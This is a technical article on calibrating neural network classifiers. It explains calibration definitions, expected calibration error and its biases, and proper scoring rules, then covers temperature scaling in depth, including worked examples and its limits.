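# Temperature scaling, histogram binning, label smoothing and focal loss for classifier calibration

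## Calibration and how it is measured

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are right. If a network labels a thousand scans "benign" with probability 0.9, about nine hundred of them should be benign. A classifier can be calibrated without being very accurate, for example if it assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. A more accurate classifier that is right 95% of the time is still miscalibrated if it assigns 0.999 to every answer. Calibration matters when people act on the probability as well as the label, as when a hospital passes every case below some confidence to a doctor.

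Neural networks are often badly calibrated after training. Post-hoc methods leave the trained network unchanged and correct its outputs using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held out from training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, while histogram binning replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency of the outcome among calibration examples with similar predictions. Label smoothing and focal loss instead change the loss that training minimises. Evaluating any of these methods requires deciding which quantities should match and how to measure the mismatch, and both questions are less settled than the everyday definition of calibration suggests.

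### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classification network ends in one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A network with three classes might output the logits (4, 2, 1) for an input. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts class 1, and its confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, is 0.844.

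Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to each of the logits (4, 2, 1) leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling them to (8, 4, 2) gives probabilities of 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, which keeps the same prediction but raises its confidence from 84.4% to 98.0%. Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and add to one, but not that class 1 is correct in 84.4% of cases like this one, and "cases like this one" can mean at least three things.

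### Three definitions

Write X for the input, Y for its true class and f(X) for the vector of probabilities. Full calibration requires that

P(Y = k | f(X) = p) = pₖ for every class k and every vector p.

In the example, among all inputs that receive exactly (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), 84.4% must belong to class 1, 11.4% to class 2 and 4.2% to class 3.

Classwise calibration requires P(Y = k | fₖ(X) = q) = q for each class k. For example, among all inputs for which class 2 gets probability 0.114, 11.4% must belong to class 2, whatever probabilities the other two classes get. Top-label calibration considers only the predicted class. Among all predictions made with confidence 0.844, for example, 84.4% must be correct, whichever class is predicted. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call this condition perfect calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and most published calibration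 figures refer to it.

Full calibration implies the other two, since each of them averages over a larger group of inputs, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a classifier might answer "cat" and "dog" equally often, always with confidence 0.8, and be right in 90% of its cat answers and 70% of its dog answers. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is top-label calibrated, but the probability for each class is off by ten points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example of why this matters. A system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and 40% spread over a long list of other conditions. The patient most needs the 10% to be right, but top-label calibration does not constrain it.

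### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Confidence is continuous, so a test set will rarely contain two predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.844. People therefore group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

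Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The table below shows an invented test of 100 predictions, all with a confidence of at least 0.4. The prediction with logits (4, 2, 1) would fall in the last row.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
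|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.71 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.93 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.108. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE uses absolute gaps and so does not show their direction. Some authors also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.11. Classwise calibration error applies the same sum to the probabilities of one class at a time and averages the results over the classes (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023, *Calibration of Neural Networks*).

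### Where ECE misleads

If the three rows of the table are merged into one bin, the average confidence is 0.778 and the accuracy is 0.71. The ECE falls from 0.108 to 0.068, though no prediction has changed, because the underconfident bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the others. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error. For any set of bins, they can construct an artificial case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They found the same effect in a real image classifier, VGG16, after correcting its outputs with a fitted logistic curve. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the customary 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

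Adding bins has a drawback, because a finite test set then leaves fewer predictions in each bin and the measured accuracy becomes noisier. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has ten predictions in a bin, all with confidence 0.8, the expected number of correct answers is eight. Chance will often make it seven or nine, and the gap between accuracy and confidence averages about 0.10. With a thousand predictions in the bin, the gap averages about 0.01. Because ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, they don't cancel across bins, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive score.

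So one bias pushes the estimate down and another pushes it up, and the second depends on the accuracy of the model. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, work this out for the squared gap in a bin of n examples, where the upward bias is

(Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C]) / n.

A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. Var[A] is largest when accuracy is near 50%, so ECE overstates the miscalibration of a weaker model more than that of a strong one. This effect can reverse a finding. In one family of image networks, after temperature scaling, Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between classification error and ECE, but whether ECE rose or fell with error depended on the number of bins.

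In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared several estimators on simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they knew, with confidences modelled on those of real networks. Estimators using bins with equal numbers of predictions were consistently less biased than those using the usual equal-width bins, which put most of an accurate network's predictions into the top bin. In a further simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. These thresholds do not carry over exactly to ECE as defined above, because their measure is the root of the average squared gap. They also used each estimator to choose among three post-hoc methods for each of ten trained networks. The usual binned estimate led to the same choice as their best reconstruction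 of the true error for three of the ten networks, while their own estimator, which uses an adaptive number of equal-count bins, did so for seven.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) supports this. On one network, measures with adaptive bins ranked the correction methods more consistently than measures with equal-width bins, with a mean rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.37. A difference of half a percentage point in ECE on a test set of a few thousand images is therefore weak evidence that one method is better calibrated than another.

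A more theoretical complaint is that ECE is discontinuous. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) illustrates this with two equally common inputs, one always negative and one always positive. A classifier that gives both a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts change to 1/2 − ε for the negative input and 1/2 + ε for the positive one, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to nearly 1/2, however small ε is. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that ECE is hard to estimate efficiently even with two classes. The discontinuity may matter less in practice, since *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) finds that ECE and a smoothed, continuous version give almost identical results across various models on three standard image benchmarks. That finding does not address ECE's remaining fault, which no better estimator could repair.

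A useless forecast can be perfectly calibrated. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns every image a 0.5 chance of being a dog, which is calibrated on a collection of half cats and half dogs. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *CalArena*, a benchmark of post-hoc methods with nearly 2,000 experiments. They note that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to ignore its output and always predict the class frequencies in the calibration set.

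### Proper scoring rules

To penalize such a forecast, a measure must compare each prediction with its outcome. Two standard measures that do this are the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or cross-entropy, and the Brier score. The NLL is the average of −log of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability vector and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over examples. For the example with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the NLL is 0.17 and the Brier score is 0.04 if the true class is class 1. If it is class 3, they are 3.17 and 1.64.

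The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) are both proper scoring rules, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.61, while forecasting 0.9 gives 0.76, because the lower loss when the event happens does not make up for the higher loss when it doesn't. The two rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, whereas the NLL grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true class approaches zero, so a single confident error can dominate the average NLL.

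Neither score is a measure of calibration alone, since a sharper classifier also gets a lower loss. But each splits exactly into two parts. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, trace the split to work on weather forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s and write it as follows. Let C be the true distribution of classes among inputs that receive the same output f(X). Then

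expected loss = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)].

The first term is the calibration error, the distance d between the predicted probabilities p and the true class probabilities C among cases that receive that prediction. This is the squared distance for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Cₖ log(Cₖ / pₖ), for NLL. The second term is the refinement error, the uncertainty e about the class that remains once the output is known. It equals Σ Cₖ(1 − Cₖ) for the Brier score and the entropy of C for NLL. The refinement error is zero if the output determines the class, and changing the predicted probabilities does not affect it as long as different outputs stay different.

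In the cats and dogs example, the constant forecast of 0.5 has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.5. A classifier that always puts 0.99 on its answer and is right 90% of the time, for both cats and dogs, has a calibration error of 2 × 0.09² = 0.016 and a refinement error of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, for a Brier score of 0.196. The constant forecast has the better ECE, 0 compared with 0.09, but the classifier has a much better Brier score and is more useful for telling whether a picture shows a dog.

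Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible post-hoc correction, and that the calibration error is the loss this correction would remove. A post-hoc method can never lower the refinement error, but it can raise it by giving the same probability to cases that the network had scored differently. If the Brier score falls after a correction, the calibration error must therefore have fallen by more than any rise in the refinement error. For that reason, *CalArena* ranks methods by how much they reduce the Brier score. It reports ECE only as a diagnostic, because binned ECE favours corrections that are themselves based on bins.

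### Why training with cross-entropy can produce overconfidence

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a proper scoring rule, so training on it would produce calibrated probabilities given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. That guarantee does not hold for a network trained for many passes over a fixed set of examples.

Suppose a training example of class 1 has logits (4, 2, 1). The prediction is already correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.170. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to 0.021, and tripling them lowers it to 0.003. Scaling them up further always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero for finite logits. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, scaling up all the logits therefore lowers the loss on nearly all of them, and few misclassified examples remain whose loss could rise.

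The network makes mistakes on new data. If it always produces these same logits on a test set where class 1 is correct in 80% of cases and class 2 in the rest, the average loss is 0.57 at the original scale. The loss rises to 0.82 when the logits double and to 1.20 when they triple, while the test error rate stays at 20%.

Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017, and later work still starts from their diagnosis. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, in a variant that randomly skips layers during training, on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test NLL both dropped at once. The NLL then rose for the rest of the run, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They argued that the network gained accuracy at the expense of well-modelled probabilities, and that large networks do overfit, but in their probabilities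 rather than their predicted labels.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compares a 110-layer ResNet with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, on the same images. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%. Across the paper's image and text datasets, most networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The exceptions were on two easy datasets with error rates of 2% to 3%, which left little room for miscalibration.

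Guo and colleagues also varied one factor at a time. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks with batch normalisation, a rescaling of the signals between layers that makes training easier. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE, and kept lowering it well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. These results fit the mechanism, since capacity makes it easier to fit every training example and weight decay discourages large logits, but Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

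Berta and colleagues split the validation loss into calibration and refinement terms while training a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, and found that the two terms reach their minimums at different epochs. Practitioners commonly stop at the epoch with the lowest total loss, which minimizes neither term. In Guo's run, the falling test error suggests that the network was still getting better at telling classes apart while its calibration got worse. If so, the rising NLL was no reason to stop. Berta and colleagues recommend training until the refinement term is lowest and then correcting calibration.

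### What newer networks do

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. People had believed in such a trend for some years because of the 2017 results of Guo and colleagues. The most accurate families at the time of the newer study included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which also does without convolutions. Both were better calibrated than the networks of 2017, before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE on ordinary test images, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but the differences between families were larger. The amount of pretraining could not explain those differences. For one ResNet, pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images gave an ECE after temperature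 scaling of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains the differences, though they do not isolate which part of it would be responsible.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older designs with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet. The newer designs were more accurate but worse calibrated because they were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for a vision transformer. These results only partly contradict those of Minderer and colleagues, although the paper presents them as a contradiction. The vision transformer still did well, and the poorly calibrated models came later. Hekler and colleagues also examined only one trained model per design, whereas Minderer and colleagues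 had many, so the claim that newer networks are underconfident rests on three models. On four sets of medical images, the ranking changed, and the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were the best calibrated.

Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes but do not separate their effects. The training recipe is a plausible cause. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) covers recent networks trained with label smoothing to classify brain scans, and all their fitted temperatures lay between 0.58 and 0.68. A temperature below 1 enlarges the logits and raises confidence, so all of these models were underconfident on the validation data.

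The direction of the error can also change within a single model. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is well calibrated before tuning, but according to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), tuning its prompts makes it underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. In models that answer questions about images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning before the answer usually worsens the calibration of the answer's probability, in one case raising the ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. A remedy based on the 2017 assumption that networks are overconfident would lower their confidence, which would worsen the calibration of a model like ConvNeXt.

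## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained classifier by dividing all its logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature flattens them and lowers the confidence, while a temperature below 1 sharpens them, so the method can correct an underconfident ConvNeXt as well as an overconfident ResNet. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

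Guo and colleagues popularized the method in 2017, lowering the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective post-hoc method. With two classes, it is a special case of Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the logit using a slope and a shift, whereas temperature scaling fits only the slope.

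### Fitting the temperature

The temperature is fitted after the network has been trained, with its weights frozen. The practitioner runs the network once over the calibration set, stores the logits and true labels, and finds the temperature that minimises the average NLL. Trying another temperature only requires dividing the stored logits by a different number. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second.

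The search is easy because the problem is convex in the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. For one example with true class y, the loss is log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − βz_y. Averaging this loss L over the calibration set and differentiating twice gives

dL/dβ = average of (E[z] − z_y)

d²L/dβ² = average of Var[z]

Here E[z] and Var[z] are the mean and variance of an example's logits, weighted by its probabilities at that temperature. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is convex in β. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, add that it is strictly convex unless every example has all its logits tied. The loss is not convex in T, because it levels off at log K for K classes as T grows, but it still has no more than one minimum. Almost any one-dimensional solver will find it. Bisection works, for instance, because a positive slope at some β means that β is too large. Scikit-learn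 uses a similarly simple method due to Brent.

At the minimum, the slope is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit. Equivalently, the observed cross-entropy equals the expected cross-entropy, which is the loss the model would have if the labels were drawn from its own corrected probabilities. This expected loss is the average entropy of the predictions. An overconfident model's observed loss is higher than its expected loss, and fitting raises T until the two are equal.

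For the doubled logits (8, 4, 2) from the previous section, with class 1 correct in 80% of cases and class 2 in the rest, the uncorrected confidence is 0.980 and the average loss is 0.82. The average true-class logit is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, which the expected logit matches at T ≈ 2.13. The probabilities become 0.825, 0.126 and 0.049, and the observed and expected losses are both 0.568. The confidence still exceeds the accuracy of 0.80 because the third class has a probability of about 5% but never occurs. Fitting T matches only one average over the calibration set, so individual probabilities can still be wrong.

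### When the calibration set contains no errors

If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, raising β lowers the loss on all of them, and no finite β minimizes it. The fitted temperature then goes to zero, and the corrected model gives probability 1 to each of its answers. A single error prevents this because the loss on that example grows without limit as β rises.

In rare cases a fitted temperature of zero is right, because the input determines the class and the network has learned the rule, but a small calibration set is the more likely cause. A classifier with 98% accuracy has about a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 examples, and temperature scaling would then make it badly overconfident on new ones. If it makes one error when two or three would be typical, the fitted temperature is above zero but probably still too low.

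Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to require T ≥ 1, so that the corrected model is never more confident than the original. This is safe for an overconfident network, but it prevents any correction of underconfidence and would have left the underconfident brain-scan classifiers unchanged. The other, which Berta and colleagues suggest, is a form of Laplace smoothing, a standard technique that adds a small invented count to every outcome. Errors then never appear impossible, and the temperature can still fall below 1.

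### Fitting on NLL or on ECE

Some practitioners instead choose the T that minimizes ECE. ECE jumps whenever a prediction crosses a bin edge, so gradients are of little use, and the usual procedure is a grid search over temperatures. In the worked case, that search would choose T ≈ 2.30, where the confidence is 0.80 and the ECE is zero. The NLL would be 0.570, slightly worse than the 0.568 at T = 2.13.

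According to Mattei and Loureiro, Clarté and colleagues (2023) proposed a related method that needs no bins. It chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy over the whole calibration set. Clarté and colleagues found it competitive with minimising NLL and proved that it can do better on some synthetic tasks. In the worked case, it also gives a temperature of 2.30.

The case for choosing the temperature T by minimising ECE is that NLL is sensitive to extreme errors. If the top logit exceeds the true-class logit by 20, the NLL on that example is at least 20/T, so a few mislabelled images can raise the temperature for every other input. In ECE, each of them counts as one wrong answer. Temperature scaling also avoids a common objection to optimising ECE, which is that a useless constant forecast can have an ECE of zero. It keeps the predicted classes and their accuracy,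 so it cannot turn a good classifier into such a forecast.

A grid search for the temperature that minimizes binned ECE has the same faults as binned ECE, so the chosen temperature can depend on the number of bins. NLL also uses the probability assigned to the true class when the prediction is wrong, while ECE ignores it.

Experiments suggest that the choice of objective matters little for a single temperature. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) fitted a single temperature to ImageNet classifiers using several objectives, including their own smoothed ECE. For a ResNet-50, fitting on NLL gave an ECE of 2.04% and fitting on their smoothed ECE gave 2.12%. For a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the figures were 3.73% and 3.08%. An older smoothed ECE did worse than NLL on the ResNet-50 (3.16%) and better on the ViT-B/16 (3.10%). The smoothed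 objectives are related to the binned ECE that a grid search would use but differ from it, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives no strong reason to abandon NLL for a single temperature.

### The shape of the distribution

The logits (4, 2, 1) illustrate how temperature changes the predicted probabilities. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and log 3 ≈ 1.10 when three classes are equally likely.

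| T | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 1 ÷ class 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 54.6 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 2.7 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 | 1.2 | 1.09 |

The softmax denominator cancels when one class probability is divided by another, which leaves

pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T) = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/T).

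Temperature scaling raises every ratio between two class probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 2, each ratio becomes its square root, so a ratio of 7.4 becomes 2.7. Large ratios shrink by a larger factor than small ones, but no ratio crosses 1, so the classes keep their order. As T goes to infinity, all the ratios approach 1 and the prediction becomes uniform. As T goes to zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1.

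Temperature scaling can be applied without access to the logits. Raising each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the resulting values gives the same output as dividing the logits by T before the softmax.

### Entropy, distance and linear corrections

Mattei and Loureiro prove that the pattern in the table is general. Entropy equals log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − βE[z], and its derivative with respect to β is −β Var[z]. This is never positive, so entropy falls as β increases and rises as T increases. Mattei and Loureiro also cover a stronger property, majorisation, for which mathematicians proved the matching result in 1965. When T increases, the top class loses probability, the top two classes together lose probability, and so on, unless the logits are tied. Any reasonable measure of spread therefore changes in the same direction as entropy.

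This holds for each input, but averages over inputs can behave differently. Suppose that in a two-class problem, the logit for class A is 4 above the logit for class B on a third of inputs and 1 below it on the rest. At T = 1, the average probability of A is 0.507. At T = 2, every prediction is less certain, but the average rises to 0.545, further from an even split. Someone who uses a classifier to estimate how common each class is should check that estimate again after changing the temperature.

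The second result is that, among all distributions q with a given entropy, the closest to the original p is p at some temperature. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ), which equals minus the entropy of q minus the average of log p under q. With the entropy fixed, minimizing the divergence means maximizing that average, which gives a q proportional to p^β, where β = 1/T. For example, p = (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) has an entropy of 0.36, and the nearest distribution with entropy 0.9 is about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), which is p at T ≈ 2.7. The theorem assumes that every class has nonzero probability and that one class is more probable than any other.

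Guo and colleagues had similarly shown that, over a whole calibration set, temperature scaling has the highest total entropy of all probability assignments whose average expected logit equals the average true-class logit. Both results justify the form of the correction once someone has decided how uncertain the predictions should be, but they do not show that one temperature gives each input the right amount of uncertainty.

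The third result concerns corrections of the form Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector, which are more flexible than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling fits all of W and b, and vector scaling requires W to be diagonal. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if such a correction keeps the top class for every z, it is temperature scaling. When all the logits are zero, every class is tied. The correction must preserve the tie, so all entries of b are equal. Similar tests with two and three tied classes show that the off-diagonal entries within each column of W are equal. Each corrected logit is therefore β times the original logit plus a term that is the same for all classes, and softmax removes that term.

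A more flexible method must therefore either be nonlinear or risk changing some predictions. A changed prediction is not necessarily worse, so the theorem does not show that matrix scaling is a bad method. But changing the predictions of a very accurate classifier can improve it only a little, and Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for such classifiers. They leave open why temperature scaling works so well in practice when the ideal correction is generally nonlinear, even in very simple problems.

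### Origins

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration. The parameter came from statistical physics, where the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T). In a classifier, the negative logit corresponds to the energy. Machine learning researchers already used temperature for distillation, which trains a small model on the softened outputs of a larger one.

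Mattei and Loureiro trace the calibration idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 proposed a test for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. The test multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by β, fits β to the outcomes, and checks whether β differs from 1. An estimate above 1 means the forecasts vary in the right direction but not enough, which corresponds to an underconfident classifier with T below 1. An estimate between 0 and 1 means they vary too much. Medical researchers still use versions of this test to check models that predict disease. Cox wanted to detect miscalibration, while the 2017 temperature scaling method uses the same fitted number to correct it and handles many classes.

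### The order of examples can change

Temperature scaling never changes the order of classes within one example, but it can change which of two examples has the higher confidence. At T = 1, the logits (2, 0, −10) give a confidence of 0.88 and (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) give 0.91. At T = 2, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.69, and they are equal at T ≈ 1.44. The top class in the second example has a larger lead, but it has two close competing classes instead of one, and the number of competing classes matters more at high temperatures. With only two classes, there is always one competing class, so the order of the examples cannot change.

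Temperature scaling may change which cases a classifier is least confident about, which matters for a hospital that passes those cases to a doctor. Scaling does not change the refinement error of the full output, because different probability vectors remain different afterward. But the confidence alone can get better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) measured a small loss of this kind. They rejected the least confident predictions first and scored the accuracy of the remainder, averaged over rejection rates. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the score from 93.96 to 93.62. It also fell by 0.10 to 0.26 in their three other comparisons, but these drops were smaller than the differences between training runs. A practitioner who needs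 to rank cases could use the original confidences for that and report the corrected ones.

### What a single temperature cannot fix

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction. If a network is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, using one temperature to correct the first group makes the second group more underconfident. In the earlier example, where every answer has confidence 0.8 but cat answers are right more often than dog answers, no temperature can give cat and dog answers different confidences.

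Temperature scaling sometimes raises overall ECE. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, found that it raised the ECE of MobileNetV2, a compact ImageNet classifier, from 2.98% to 5.91%. Fitting the temperature lowers NLL on the calibration set, which does not guarantee a lower ECE. Joy and colleagues found a smaller increase, from 0.92% to 1.88%, in a wide ResNet that was trained on the Brier score and already well calibrated on CIFAR-10.

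Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, identify a limit that no choice of temperature can overcome. They consider a problem with k classes, many of which overlap with a few others, so that some inputs could belong to either of two classes. In the simplest version, the correct prediction for such an input is a probability of 1/2 for each of the two classes.

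They then assume a network that has memorised its training set. At each training point, the logit of the labelled class is far above the rest, and the other logits are all within a constant of each other. The logits also change little near the point. A new input in the overlap usually lies close to some training example, so the network confidently assigns it that example's label, which is wrong half the time. Raising the temperature moves probability from that label to all k − 1 others, when it should go to only one of them.

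Suppose an input to a 100-class network has true probabilities of 1/2 for class A and 1/2 for class B, but the network favours A and gives all other classes the same logit. The best temperature for this input gives A a probability of 0.5 and B only 0.005. The expected NLL is then 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the expected divergence from the true probabilities is at least of order (1 − α − 1/k) log k, where k is the number of classes and α ranges from 0 when the classes overlap completely to 1 when they do not overlap. A uniform guess over all classes has an error of the same order. The bound holds even if the temperature is chosen using the true distribution, so a larger calibration set would not help.

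The result is limited in two ways. First, it concerns the whole probability vector. In the example above, top-label calibration is perfect, since A has confidence 0.5 and is right half the time, so a user who looks only at the top class may never notice the failure. Second, the argument holds only if the rival's logit is not much higher than those of the other wrong classes. If A has a logit of 20, B has 18 and the other 98 classes have 0, then T = 3 gives A 0.61, B 0.31 and the rest together 0.08, which is much closer to the truth. Networks that have learned that cats resemble dogs may well produce logits like these.

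Chidambaram and Ge contrast this with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. They prove an error bound for a generalised version that blends more points at a time. Under further assumptions about the data, this bound does not grow with the number of classes or with the overlap. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, a ResNeXt-50 had an ECE of 43.7% after temperature scaling, while the same design trained with Mixup had an ECE of 8.1% without temperature scaling.

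Those experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem, because the temperatures do not appear to be optimal. On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered the NLL from 6.02 to 5.50, but a temperature high enough to make all 100 classes about equally likely would have lowered it to about log 100 = 4.61. In all nine image experiments the NLL fell by roughly 9%, which is what a temperature of about 1.1 would do to a very overconfident network. The optimiser probably stopped early. Chidambaram and Ge instead attribute the small benefit to their training setup. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they trained without weight decay or data augmentation until the training error reached zero. That setup matches their theory but is far from how people normally train image classifiers.

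### Temperatures that depend on the input

Another response is to compute a separate temperature for each input. All logits of an input still share one positive temperature, so the predicted class stays the same, but confidence can now rise for one input and fall for another. The ideal temperature is close to 0 for a correct prediction and high for a wrong one, so a model that predicts temperatures is learning to predict errors. The methods differ mainly in the information they give this model.

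Tomani and colleagues compute the temperature from the ten largest logits, sorted by size, using a small neural network with two hidden layers of five units each. They train this network on the squared error of the resulting probabilities. Joy and colleagues use the internal features from which the classifier computes its logits. A variational autoencoder learns where the features of each class usually lie, and the temperature depends on how typical the input is of each class. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, animals mostly received higher temperatures than vehicles and other objects, and the temperature rose along the path from an average car to an average bird.

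Guo, Tao and colleagues use only the margin between the two largest logits. They show that this margin bounds the temperature needed to reach a given confidence. For example, with three classes and a margin of 2, a confidence of 0.8 requires a temperature between 0.96 and 1.44, whatever the third logit is. The largest logit alone gives no such bound, because adding a constant to all the logits changes the largest logit but not the predicted probabilities. They train a 49-parameter network on their smoothed ECE.

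The table gives ECE in percent for two networks from each paper.

| Study | Network and data | Uncorrected | One temperature | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomani and colleagues | VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 12.96 | 3.64 | 0.82 |
| Tomani and colleagues | MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 2.98 | 5.91 | 1.43 |
| Joy and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 5.76 | 3.76 | 2.95 |
| Joy and colleagues | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 8.92 | 7.64 | 4.51 |
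| Guo, Tao and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.53 | 5.61 | 1.37 |
| Guo, Tao and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.48 |

The improvement over a single temperature is large in most rows, and the MobileNetV2 failure disappears. Joy and colleagues also report that, in most of their comparisons, the adjusted confidences are slightly better for rejecting errors than the original ones, which a single temperature did not achieve. The extra flexibility requires more calibration data. With all 12,500 ImageNet calibration images, the method of Tomani and colleagues had less than half the ECE of ordinary temperature scaling, averaged over five networks, but with a tenth of the images, ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE about 30% lower.

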